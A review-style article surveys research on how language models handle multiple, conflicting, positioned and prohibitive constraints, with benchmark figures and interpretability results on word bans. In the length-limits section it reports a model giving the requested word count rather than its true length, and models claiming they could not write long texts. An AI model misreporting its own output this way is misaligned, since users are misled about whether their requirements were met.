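| Include certain words, but avoid a letter they contain | The words (73–100%) | The letter ban (0–7%) |
| Use no digits, but include numbers written as digits | The ban on digits (84–91%) | The numbers (0%) |
| Alternate short and long sentences, but make lengths steadily rise or fall | Alternation (56%) | Steady change (7%) |

The models have no general preference for requirements or prohibitions. They favor a requirement in the first row and a prohibition in the second, though Vasileva reads the second row as a preference for prohibitions over requirements. The models may instead keep whichever constraint is closer to ordinary writing. Ordinary prose contains few digits, mixes long and short sentences, and is very hard to write without a common letter. In longer prompts, with two to six compatible constraints added, models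 still included the required words in 82–89% of cases and obeyed the letter ban in at most 4%.

Two other contradictions produced more surprising results. One prompt banned the letter "r" and asked for an ordered list of animals whose names all contain it, such as rabbit and raven. Models got the list right in 33% of responses and obeyed the ban in 7%, although they usually follow letter bans more reliably than they solve ordering puzzles as prompts grow. The other contradiction was between linking each sentence to the next with a shared word and never repeating a word. Models linked the sentences in 62% of responses and avoided repetition in 2%. Vasileva suggests that models preserve the constraint they have put more work into, but each result rests on only three prompts. A simpler explanation is that a single slip anywhere in the text breaks a ban on a letter or on repetition.

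Most of the impossible prompts (389) had many constraints, with no single contradictory pair to choose between. On these prompts, models kept the easiest constraints. They obeyed the ban on a single word in at least 90% of cases but met an exact word count in at most 7%.

### Random stacks of 22 rules

Anand and Chattaraj (August 2026) asked three models for advice on open-ended questions while imposing up to 20 rules, chosen at random from 22 that programs can check. Their main experiment included combinations that were impossible to satisfy, because nobody screens real prompts for them. The models followed single rules about 96% of the time. When given 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

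A rule to answer in JSON caused the most failures, as in the GPT-5-mini response described earlier. It is incompatible with nine of the other rules, including those that require bullet points or an opening "Answer:", so a model that answers in JSON breaks any of those nine that are in the prompt.

The 22 rules form 231 pairs, and Anand and Chattaraj count 15 of them as logically impossible. A stack of 20 rules contains 190 pairs, so on average it includes about 12 of the impossible ones (190/231 × 15). No model can follow both rules in such a pair, so part of the measured fall comes from contradictions between the rules.

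How much of the decline the impossible pairs explain depends on which rules the model gives up. The same few rules recur in these pairs, so a model could avoid all 15 contradictions by abandoning JSON, the code block around the whole response, all-lower-case text and one of two opposed length limits. As far as these pairs are concerned, it could still follow at least 16 of 20 rules, or 80%. If it kept JSON instead, it could follow only about half. GPT-5-mini's 20% is far below either figure, so impossible pairs cannot explain most of its decline.

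The other 216 pairs can in principle be satisfied together. Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% of them, which they call behavioural conflicts, fail together significantly more often than their separate rates predict. For example, Sonnet always produced exactly five bullet points or a section listing at least two assumptions when asked for one alone, but never produced both together. A writer could put the assumptions among the five bullets, so the problem may be the model's usual layout.

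The 12% figure falls outside the paper's own 95% interval, which runs from 4.6% to 11.6%. Sonnet's results contain 26 such conflicts, and 26 of 216 is 12.0%. The figure is also below the 15% that the researchers predicted before the experiment. Sonnet also had 42 pairs that succeeded together more often than expected. For instance, requiring a section can give the model an obvious place to cite its sources.

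As in CSE, word rules held up best in this study, and format and length rules did worst. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules for which compliance fell fastest (JSON, the opening "Answer:", a closing summary line and exactly five bullets) each belong to at least one impossible pair. The ranking of models also changed with the task. On programming problems with 20 rules, GPT-5-mini scored 44%, about level with Sonnet (45%) and ahead of Gemini (34%).

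### Independent failures or conflicts between constraints

Vasileva concludes that constraints fail almost independently, and that small failure rates accumulate. In their abstract, Anand and Chattaraj instead attribute failures to a structured set of conflicts between pairs of constraints. The studies measured different things, so the two accounts may not conflict.

Vasileva measured whether two constraints tend to fail in the same responses, using a statistic, φ, that is 0 when their failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. φ averaged 0.067 across 601 pairs. The few high values came from constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences fails both a sentence count and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter. Anand and Chattaraj compared the rate at which both of two rules succeeded with the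 rates for each rule alone.

Suppose a model follows each of two rules 90% of the time when that rule appears alone, but only 60% of the time when both appear. If its failures on the two rules are independent in the shared prompts, it follows both in 36% of responses, and φ is 0. Vasileva's method would correctly show independent failures. Anand and Chattaraj's would compare 36% with the 81% expected from the rates for each rule alone, and would also correctly show a serious conflict.

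Constraints can therefore interfere with each other even when φ is low, and CSE's curve suggests they do. If constraints failed independently at fixed rates, the per-constraint success rate would stay near 72% however many constraints the prompt contained. It fell to 41% at eight constraints, and GPT-5.5's fell from 98% to 80%. Lost answers and refusals explain some of the decline. But Harada and colleagues found the same combination in their writing tasks, where misses were close to independent within a prompt and each constraint was harder to meet alongside others.

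Conflicts between constraints do not easily explain GPT-5-mini's decline. It had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models (36, against 41 for Sonnet and 48 for Gemini) but declined the most. In a note to those results, Anand and Chattaraj attribute its decline to accumulation. The pattern of conflicts also correlated only weakly between models (0.23 to 0.28), even counting the 15 pairs that are impossible for every model.

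The results suggest that general load affects most constraints and that a few also clash severely, usually over the format of the whole response. Screening removes many of those clashes, which is one reason CSE found so few. Vasileva's further claim that no choice of constraints would reduce the decline goes beyond the evidence, since dropping the JSON rule from one of Anand and Chattaraj's stacks would remove up to nine contradictions.

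Whether constraints fail independently also depends on the task. The earlier version of CSE included a test in which models that can read images had to select objects from a scene under several constraints. Vasileva found an average φ of 0.89 on that test. A model that misperceived the scene tended to fail every constraint that depended on it.

### Thousands of words but not seven constraints

Arize found that GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words in a report, but when CSE gives it seven constraints, it meets all of them less than half the time. This is partly because the two tests are scored differently. Arize counted the share of required words included. GPT-5.5 also did well on CSE when scored by the share of constraints met, which was 84% when there were seven.

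The constraints also differ in how easily later writing can undo them. Once the model has written a required word, that constraint stays met, but an exact word count depends on the whole finished text. In the kettle email, adding the forgotten request for a photo might push the email over 120 words, and shortening it again might remove the apology. A CSE prompt can set seven conditions on the same few sentences, so a change that helps meet one can easily break another.

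### Length limits

Length is the most studied constraint of this type, and results depend greatly on whether the user wants an exact number, a range or a maximum. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on texts of 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). For exact targets, the score depends on the relative error *d*, the actual length minus the target, divided by the target. A text that is too short scores 100 × *e*<sup>5*d*</sup>, and one that is too long scores 100 × *e*<sup>−2*d*</sup>. With a target of 100 words, a 90-word text would score 61 and a 110-word text would score 82. Short texts are penalized more on the reasoning that users can cut text more easily than add it.

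The best model, o3-mini, averaged 75 on exact length targets, and 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. Models did much better on maximum lengths, where 19 scored above 90. For targets of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40 on exact lengths. Some models stopped early or claimed that they could not write that much.

LIFEBench also tested how accurately models report the length of their own text, by asking them to add a word count. The counts were often wrong. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the number the user had asked for even when its text was a different length, which could lead the user to believe that the text met the constraint. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that the errors of three small models grew with the length of the text. Among its Qwen3 models, those that estimated their output length more accurately also controlled it better.

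If models miss length targets because they count poorly, teaching them to count should help. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models to hit length targets and to count the words in their own outputs. Scores on three length benchmarks rose by about 21 points on average. However, the strongest method without the counting task came within 4.6 points of that, so most of the improvement came from rewarding the right length.

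Recent models still miss exact word counts, even small ones. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models by asking them to answer simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They succeeded 49.5% of the time, with an average error of only 0.7 words. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning, so it couldn't count the words in a draft before answering.

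The phrasing of the rule mattered almost as much as the model. Success fell to 28.9% when the rule was worded as "Avoid using any number of words other than" the target. In a follow-up with nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end also lowered success, from 54.9% to 36.7%. Testing a constraint with a single template can therefore make it look harder or easier than it is. Zhan and colleagues found that some rewordings even changed which model ranked first.

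Current models follow word ranges far more easily than exact word counts. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) set ranges such as 30 to 60 words for short critiques of images. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B stayed within the range every time, while three older or smaller models did so less than half the time. So a shop owner who asks for 80 to 120 words is much more likely to get what they want than one who asks for exactly 100.

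Leading models still differ in how well they keep to length limits in longer documents. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, models wrote briefs with a cap of 3,000 words. Claude Opus 5 reached the cap in 27 of 30 briefs and Claude Fable 5.1 in 39 of 50. GPT-6 Astra reached it in none of its 50 briefs. It averaged about 2,300 words with the cap and about 7,100 without it. The benchmark cut off text past the cap, so a brief that ran over also lost any required content in that text.

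*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst recent scores. It adapted LIFEBench to ask for lengths in tokens, which models cannot easily count in their own text. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored below 54 on exact targets. They scored about 99 or 100 on minimums but only 52 to 73 on maximums, which means that they mostly wrote too much. These scores aren't comparable with the original benchmark's, and few users would specify a length in tokens.

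### Planning, checking, retrying and rewriting

If models miss constraints because they start writing without a plan, telling them to plan first should help. Vasileva tested this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against a control with the same output budget and no planning instruction. Planning made no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it. GPT-5.5 and Claude always followed the planning instruction, so ignoring it doesn't explain their results. The findings are consistent with the gains from reasoning in COMPLEXIF, because models write the plan before there is any text to count or check.

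Vasileva got slightly better results by giving the same models their own responses and asking them to correct any mistakes. The all-constraints rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude. DeepSeek may have gained the most partly because the second pass gave it another chance to finish an answer.

Correction helps more when something other than the model finds the errors. In the coding benchmark above, telling models which constraints their programs had violated raised constraint satisfaction from 63.0% to 83.4% over four rounds, though those models were from 2025. Vasileva's models had to find their own mistakes, and a model that miscounts words while writing may miscount them again while checking.

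Another option is to generate several responses and keep one that passes. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>, which is 67% for a model that succeeds 20% of the time. Vasileva tested this with five attempts per prompt on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, where independent attempts would have gained 51 to 54. The five responses to a prompt were nearly always different, but they tended to fail together. Retries also need a program that can recognise a successful response, which rules out constraints such as "apologise".

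Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each stack of rules once, grouping related rules, merging overlaps and saying which rule takes priority in a conflict. The new prompt was a numbered checklist that ended with an instruction to verify every item. For stacks of 8 to 20 rules, it raised the per-constraint compliance rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet's rate fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

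A further test with nine models from three companies gave a similar result. The weaker models generally gained most, and the largest model from each company changed little. Gemini Pro lost 1 point, Claude Opus lost 2 and GPT-5.5 gained 4. Those figures come from a single run with 20 rules. Anand and Chattaraj did not compare the rewritten prompts with ones that a competent person had written, so some of the benefit may come from replacing a disorganised list.

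The rewriter kept every rule, including those that contradicted each other, so the contradictory pairs remained impossible to satisfy. With 20 rules, rewriting raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed from 20% to 32%. Padding the original prompt to a similar length raised it by less than one percentage point, and sorting the rules by category without rewriting them raised it by one point.

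## Experiments that move a constraint within the prompt

Sorting the rules by category did almost nothing for GPT-5-mini, but a constraint's place in the prompt could still matter in other ways. Many people believe that models drop clauses in the middle of a prompt or near its end. The belief about the middle comes largely from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues on how models find facts. The models had to answer a question from a set of documents. According to Kutomanov, their accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer was at the very beginning or very end of the input and noticeably lower when it was in the middle.

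Later papers often extend this result to instructions. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted between 660 and 1,330 rule violations per model in business tasks. It links them to the U-shaped result and suggests that long reference passages may distract a model from the rules. But finding a fact differs from obeying rules, because a question usually needs one passage and the others are distractions, whereas every rule in a prompt applies to the answer. Only a test with rules can show whether the U-shape applies to them.

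### Shuffling the same constraints

In the kettle email, the request for a photo came fourth of five conditions. The model may have dropped it because it came late or because it is easy to leave out, and a single prompt can't separate the two explanations. Testing the same five conditions in different orders can. Five conditions have 120 possible orders, but moving the top condition to the bottom each time puts every condition in every position once, using only five prompts. If the photo request fails in every position, the request itself is the problem, whereas if whichever condition comes fourth tends to fail, the problem is the position.

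Ordinary prompts are a poor guide to the effect of position because people don't order constraints randomly. Many people describe the task first and add a word limit or a format at the end, and exact lengths are among the constraints that models miss most. Late constraints would therefore fail more often even if position had no effect.

Averaging compliance by position can also hide an effect of order. Suppose models follow hard constraints more often when they come early in a list and easy ones more often when they come late, by the same amount. Every position would then have the same average, but models would follow more constraints overall when the hard ones came first. Researchers have to compare whole orderings of the list to detect this.

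### Putting the hardest constraints first

In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested how six models, among them Llama 3 in two sizes and GPT-4o mini, handled the same constraints in different orders. They paired each of 200 writing tasks with ten sets of seven constraints and put every set in 12 orders, which made 24,000 prompts. They measured how often the models followed each type of constraint and counted the types with the lowest rates as the hardest.

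They then gave each order a score, the Constraint Difficulty Distribution Index:

CDDI = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Here *n* is the number of constraints, *C* is the number of pairs in which the harder constraint comes first, and *D* is the number in which the easier one comes first. Seven constraints make 21 pairs. A list that runs from hardest to easiest scores 1, and the reverse scores −1. Swapping two adjacent constraints in the hardest-first list lowers the score to (20 − 1)/21, or about 0.90.

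Most models did better as the index rose. With all seven constraints in one message, the per-constraint rate differed between extreme orders by about 7 points for Llama 3 8B and 5 for Qwen2.5 7B. For Llama 3 70B, order made a clear difference only with nine constraints. When the user instead gave the task first and then added one constraint per message, the gap grew to about 10 points or more for every model, and to about 25 for both Llama 3 models.

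The results for Llama 3 8B by type of constraint, listed roughly from hardest to easiest, show where these gains came from:

| Type of constraint | One message, easiest first | One message, hardest first | Several messages, easiest first | Several messages, hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 28% | 30% | 63% | 44% |
| Language of the response | 28% | 67% | 64% | 71% |
| No commas | 23% | 53% | 54% | 70% |
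| Format, such as bullets or a title | 71% | 78% | 22% | 81% |
| Keywords | 69% | 77% | 58% | 85% |
| Capital or small letters | 50% | 59% | 63% | 64% |
| Fixed ending or quotation marks | 63% | 57% | 11% | 73% |
| Added content, such as a postscript | 81% | 75% | 17% | 87% |
| All constraints | 53% | 61% | 44% | 71% |

In a single message, the language and comma rules gained 39 and 30 points when they moved to the front, while the two easiest types lost 6 or 7 points when they moved to the back. Both groups therefore scored higher when they came early, which is an ordinary primacy effect. The hardest-first order scored higher overall because the hard constraints gained more from moving forward than the easy ones lost from moving back.

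When the constraints were spread across several messages, the pattern mostly reversed. The model satisfied a request for added content 17% of the time when it came first and 87% when it came last. Compliance with fixed endings rose by a similar amount, and the model followed even the length limit more often when it came late. This is probably because the model rewrote its text after each message, so a postscript from an early draft could disappear in a later one. Zeng and colleagues describe the results in both settings as a preference for hard-to-easy orders, but the reasons for that preference seem nearly opposite in the two settings.

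Reordering did not make Llama 3 8B reliable. It met all seven constraints in 2.0% of single-message responses with the easiest constraints first and 3.5% with the hardest first. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier. The newer models in COMPLEXIF showed no such gap between early and recent constraints, but Xu and colleagues had them write only the final response, so they could not have lost a constraint in earlier drafts of their own.

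### Models that favour early or late constraints

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* measured compliance at each position in longer lists. Purpura, Wang and their colleagues at the bank Capital One had seven models write marketing emails, reviews, help-page entries and memos that had to meet 1 to 20 constraints. They generated 765,472 shuffled prompts and kept 4,000, chosen so that each of 21 constraints appeared about equally often at every list length and fairly evenly across positions.

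Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B and two Llama models more reliably followed constraints early in the list, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B did better on late ones. Compliance also fell in nearly all the models when a prompt had more than 15 constraints, and the drop was steeper for the two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

That drop complicates the evidence for an early advantage, because the score for each position pools lists of different lengths. The score for first place includes every list, while the score for twentieth includes only lists of 20. A model that met 90% of constraints in lists of up to 15 and 80% in longer ones, regardless of position, would score 87.5% for first place and 80% for twentieth, falsely suggesting a primacy effect of 7.5 points. This could explain some or all of the early advantage of Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The late advantage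 of Claude, Gemini and Mixtral is more convincing, because pooling lowers late scores relative to early ones.

Compliance by Claude and Gemini also spiked at position 19 and fell sharply at position 20. With prompts spread evenly over list lengths, only about 200 of the 4,000 had a twentieth constraint, so each of the 21 constraints appeared there about ten times. A few more hard constraints than usual at that position could produce the fall.

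Purpura and colleagues suggest that the opposite biases come from differences in architecture. Mixtral is a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each token. They wonder whether Claude and Gemini share this design, but acknowledge that they can't check because those models are closed. An older experiment by Li and colleagues, which Kutomanov summarises, gives some reason to doubt the explanation. Models had to write texts that included 3 to 20 listed words, with the lists in many different orders. Llama 2 13B included early words more often and Llama 2 7B included late ones more often, although the two are different sizes of the same design.

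### Tests that found no consistent effect

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested five open models for the lost-in-the-middle pattern, using shuffled lists of up to ten constraints, and found no consistent effect of position. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every CSE prompt and found that position explained under 0.1% of the variance on average, and that the direction of the effect changed with list length. A small effect is still possible, because when each result is a pass or a fail, a steady trend that explains 0.1% of the variance can amount to a difference of about 5 percentage points between first place and last.

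*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports the most direct test on a recent model. It used the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule in the agent's instruction file told it to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. McMillan kept the file at 250 lines and moved only this rule, running 50 sessions for each position.

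| Place of the rule in the file | Functions that followed it |
|---|---|
| Line 2 | 67.7% |
| Line 63 | 63.2% |
| Line 128 | 64.0% |
| Line 187 | 64.0% |
| Line 250 | 61.8% |

Without the file, the agent never wrote the comment, so all of this compliance was due to the rule. Compliance was no lower with the rule in the middle of the file than at the bottom, so the results do not form a U shape. It was slightly higher with the rule at the top than anywhere else, but the differences were not statistically significant.

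The gap between the top and bottom of the file was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about the same size, so the top's advantage could be anywhere from zero to nearly 12 points. McMillan's conclusion that the experiment rules out effects above about 6 points therefore overstates its precision. Compliance varied much more by coding task, from 45% on one to 84% on another.

The U-shape from 2023 therefore does not seem to carry over to rules in lists and files of this size. Even the studies that found a bias mostly found that it favoured one end, not both. Zeng and colleagues also looked for the U-shape in how strongly each constraint influenced Llama 3 8B's output, and did not find it.

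The tests on models released in 2026 found no general penalty for constraints placed early, in the middle or late in a list. COMPLEXIF covered Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and CSE covered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But CSE used at most 12 constraints and COMPLEXIF's formatting tasks at most three, so neither tested lists as long as those on which older models showed position biases.

### What could reconcile the results

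Opposite biases in different models would partly cancel out when averaged, which may be one reason CSE's effect is so small. But differences between models can't explain everything. Elder and colleagues' test and *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* both included Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, yet the first found no consistent effect and the second found clear biases in all three.

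The number of constraints is a more plausible explanation for the difference, since one study stopped at 10 and the other went to 20. IFScale's early-position advantage also varied with the number of constraints, peaking at 150 to 200 required words. The pooled scores may explain the rest of the difference, at least for the two Llama models.

The effect of position also depends on the kind of constraint. Llama 3 8B favoured words that came late in Li and colleagues' lists, but it followed the language and comma rules in Zeng and colleagues' prompts far better when they came early. A label such as "early-favouring" may therefore describe a model on only one test.

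In ConInstruct, He and colleagues varied the order of two conflicting constraints and found that models were more likely to follow the later one. Elder and colleagues excluded contradictory pairs, as did Vasileva, so their shuffled lists could not show this effect.

A later instruction does not always override an earlier one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that timed out in four test cases because its prompt told it to read a file when no file tools were available. An instruction not to use the tools fixed two cases when it was added below the original instruction, and a reworded version at the top fixed all four. The paper attributes this to the agent never reaching the lower instruction, which is doubtful because a model has its whole prompt in context before it writes anything. The result is weak evidence about position alone, since there were only four cases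 and the wording and position changed together.

Prompt length is the least tested of these factors. Prompts in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* averaged 222 words, so there was little text in which a model could overlook a constraint. Models may handle a rule differently when the prompt also contains a hundred pages of contracts, and much of the advice from AI companies concerns such prompts.

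### Where to put a constraint

AI companies' advice on where to place instructions varies by model. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that in complex requests the model may drop prohibitions, formatting rules and word counts that "appear too early in the prompt". It recommends putting them last, contrary to the belief that models drop late clauses. For prompts with long documents, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting instructions both above and below the documents, or above if they appear only once. Anthropic's advice for Claude, which Willison (2024) quoted in *Long context prompting tips*, was to put long documents first and the question after them, which improved responses by up to 30% in its tests. None of these pages gives enough detail to check the results, and the advice for GPT-4.1 and the older Claude models may not suit their successors.

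Moving a rule to a different part of the model's input can matter more than moving it within a list. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) placed identical instructions in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool description, or repeated them. Compliance ranged from 26% in the tool description to 65% with repetition, but the content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation as its placement. Eliav found that whether an instruction works better in the system prompt or the user message also depends on the model.

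Other studies give some support for repeating constraints. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with conversations of up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points on average, according to Kutomanov. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* restored compliance to between 90% and 100% in many cases, but it put the rule under a heading marked "important" as well as adding a closing reminder, so the gain can't be attributed to the reminder alone. That study also found that adding a second task reduced compliance most for constraints on the end of the response, such as a required closing line. A closing line comes late in the response wherever the rule appears in the prompt, so moving the rule may not help.

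With a current model and a prompt as short as the kettle email, the shop owner has little reason to worry about the order of five compatible conditions. Putting the hardest first takes no extra work and may help a small model. Removing contradictions makes more sense than relying on position to settle them. For long documents, putting instructions at both ends is a reasonable starting point, and so is restating the early constraints before the final draft in a long exchange. Anyone who depends on a particular prompt can run the rotation test on it, which takes one version of the prompt per constraint and several runs of each version.

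## Experiments on prohibitions

Google lists prohibitions among the constraints that Gemini 3 may drop. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT used to keep using em dashes even when users told it not to. These cases suggest that "do not" clauses fail more often than "do" clauses.

It is hard to compare compliance with prohibitions and requirements fairly, because a model can obey a prohibition by accident. Most replies to a complaint about a cracked kettle would omit a refund date even without a ban, but no model would quote order number 4471 unless an instruction included it. High compliance with a prohibition may therefore show only that the model was unlikely to break it anyway. Good tests measure what the model does without the ban, or word the same condition as both a prohibition and a requirement.

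### One condition worded both ways

Zhan and colleagues took the second approach with exact word counts. As described earlier, an "Avoid using" rule cut success from 49.5% to 28.9%. Success fell less with plainer negatives. It was 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than" the target number of words, and 40.8% with the same sentence using "Never". "Do not fail to answer using exactly" that number gave 50.1%, about the same as the positive version.

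Negative wording explains only part of the loss. When nine models were tested with both the "Avoid" rule and a positive wording that put the number last, the two scored within 3 points of each other.

The effect was larger when the rule was to use a given keyword exactly once. Six models complied in 77.4% of responses when the rule was worded positively, 55.3% when it used "do not" and 44.3% when it used "avoid". In most of the extra failures, the models left the keyword out, as if the rule had banned it. Negative wording sharply reduced compliance in GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Small, barely changed it in Claude Haiku 4.5 and slightly increased it in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

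In a test of strict JSON output, by contrast, compliance was higher for the "avoid" rule (20.6%) than for the positive rule (13.1%). The safest conclusion is that awkward sentences can hurt compliance, and that negative sentences are often awkward.

All these rules were effectively requirements, however they were worded. A ban on mentioning refund dates is different because it excludes something without specifying what to write instead.

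### How likely the model was to use the word anyway

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested bans on specific words with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The 2,500 prompts each had one obvious one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___" or "Paris" for "The capital of France is ___". Rana accepted a prompt only if another model gave the intended answer without having seen it. Each prompt had two versions that asked for exactly one word, and one of them also banned the obvious answer by name. Qwen answered the version with the ban 16 times per prompt, giving 40,000 samples.

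Rana's measure of temptation is semantic pressure, *P*<sub>0</sub>, the probability that the answer begins with the target word when nothing bans it. It adds up the probabilities of the word's different spellings (with or without capitals, for example) and counts only cases where the word ends there, so "Paris" counts but "Parisian" does not. The probability *p* that a sample breaks the ban roughly follows this formula:

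*p* = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × *P*<sub>0</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a word with a pressure of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.674 and the formula gives a violation rate of about 6%. For a word with a pressure of 0.9, the sum is −0.466 and the rate is about 39%.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Measured violations | Formula at the middle of the range |
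|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

Even at a pressure of 1, where the model would always give the banned word if allowed, the formula predicts violations in only 45% of samples. The formula predicts averages much better than individual cases, since prompts with the same pressure had very different violation rates.

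These rates are weak evidence of how often bans fail in ordinary use. When "Paris" is banned, there is no correct one-word answer, so the model has to break the ban or give a worse answer. Rana suggests "the city on the Seine", but that breaks the one-word limit. The study also tested only one small model and did not test requirements for comparison, so it can show when bans fail but not whether they fail more often than requirements.

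### Inside the model when a ban fails

For the internal measurements, Rana had the model always choose the most likely next token and counted a prompt as a failure if the answer contained the banned word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. About 70% of the failures had a pressure of 0.8 or more.

Rana first compared the banned word's probability with and without the ban. When pressure was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by 90 percentage points in successes but by only 19 in failures. When pressure was below 0.2, the ban lowered the probability by 2 points in successes and raised it by 41 in failures. This gap is partly circular, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the banned word stays likely, but that does not explain why the ban made the word more likely in some prompts.

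The next step was to find the layers at which successes and failures diverge. Qwen processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and each layer adds to a running internal state called the residual stream. A technique called the logit lens converts that state into word probabilities after each layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. The banned word's probability was close to zero in both groups up to layer 21, and the groups diverged between layers 22 and 27. For high-pressure prompts, the ban reduced the word's final probability from 93% to 22% in successes, but only from 94% to 86% in failures.

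Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. Rana measured how much each part raised or lowered the banned word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In the last layer, the feed-forward network added 12.4 to the score in high-pressure failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The feed-forward network therefore accounted for most of the difference between failures and successes.

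To test cause and effect, Rana used activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another. For 250 prompts, Rana ran the version with the ban but replaced the residual stream at the answer position with its value from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. Replacing it in layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect, because later layers could still get information about the ban from elsewhere in the prompt. When the model had obeyed the ban, replacing it after layer 26 raised the banned word's probability by 24 points, and doing so after layer 27 raised it by 38.

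The result for layer 27 is true by construction. The model computes its next token directly from the state after that layer, so replacing the state reproduces the answer without the ban. The results for layers 24 and 25 are more informative. Replacing the state there raised the probability by at most 7 points, so the last two layers could restore most of the suppression by reading the ban again.

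In failures, patching lowered the banned word's probability by up to 15 points, which suggests that the ban itself had made the word more likely. Rana spread the 250 prompts evenly over the five ranges of pressure, but most failures occur in the highest range. In that range, the ban lowered the word's probability on average, though not enough to prevent its use, so the increase is not typical of failures.

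### Whether naming a word backfires

Rana found that the model paid more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of cases when a ban failed and 93% of cases when it succeeded. This pattern therefore cannot explain why some bans fail, although a popular explanation is that "do not say Paris" draws the model's attention to "Paris". The first version of the paper did not check how often its proposed signs of failure also appeared in successes.

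A better sign of failure is whether the ban raises the word's probability, which happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Because successes were three times as common, those percentages correspond to about 170 failures and 240 successes. The model therefore obeyed the ban more often than not, even when naming the word made it more likely.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in most of the nine open models tested. The researchers told each model not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. The probability was usually higher soon after the ban than after the longest passages. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect.

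This comparison doesn't separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of having just read the word, since any recent mention can make a word more likely. Five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, had not been trained to follow instructions. When Mann and colleagues disabled individual attention heads (the separate units that make up attention), the ones that promoted the banned word most were in the middle layers. Rana found the decisive differences in late layers, but the two studies used different measurements and models, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

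A banned concept can also stay active inside a model that obeys the ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect concepts in the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B. They analysed only responses that avoided the banned concept. The classifiers still detected it much more strongly than when the prompt had never raised it, even if the prompt described the concept without naming it. At the last position in the prompt, the signal for a banned concept peaked in the first few layers and then faded, whereas the signal for a concept that was only mentioned stayed strong.

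A model probably has to represent a banned concept in some form to avoid it. Neither finding the concept inside the model nor seeing the model attend to the banned word is therefore evidence that the model will violate the ban.

### Taboo, where the model can paraphrase

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models play it in Italian with 194 cards from the board game. Each description could have at most 30 words, and the models also had to avoid words with the same root as a banned one. The researchers ran the same cards without the ban to see how likely the models were to use the banned words when allowed.

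| Model | Used a banned or related word, without the ban | With the ban | Valid descriptions with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.4% | 7.2% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 70.1% | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 63.4% | 1.5% | 97.4% |

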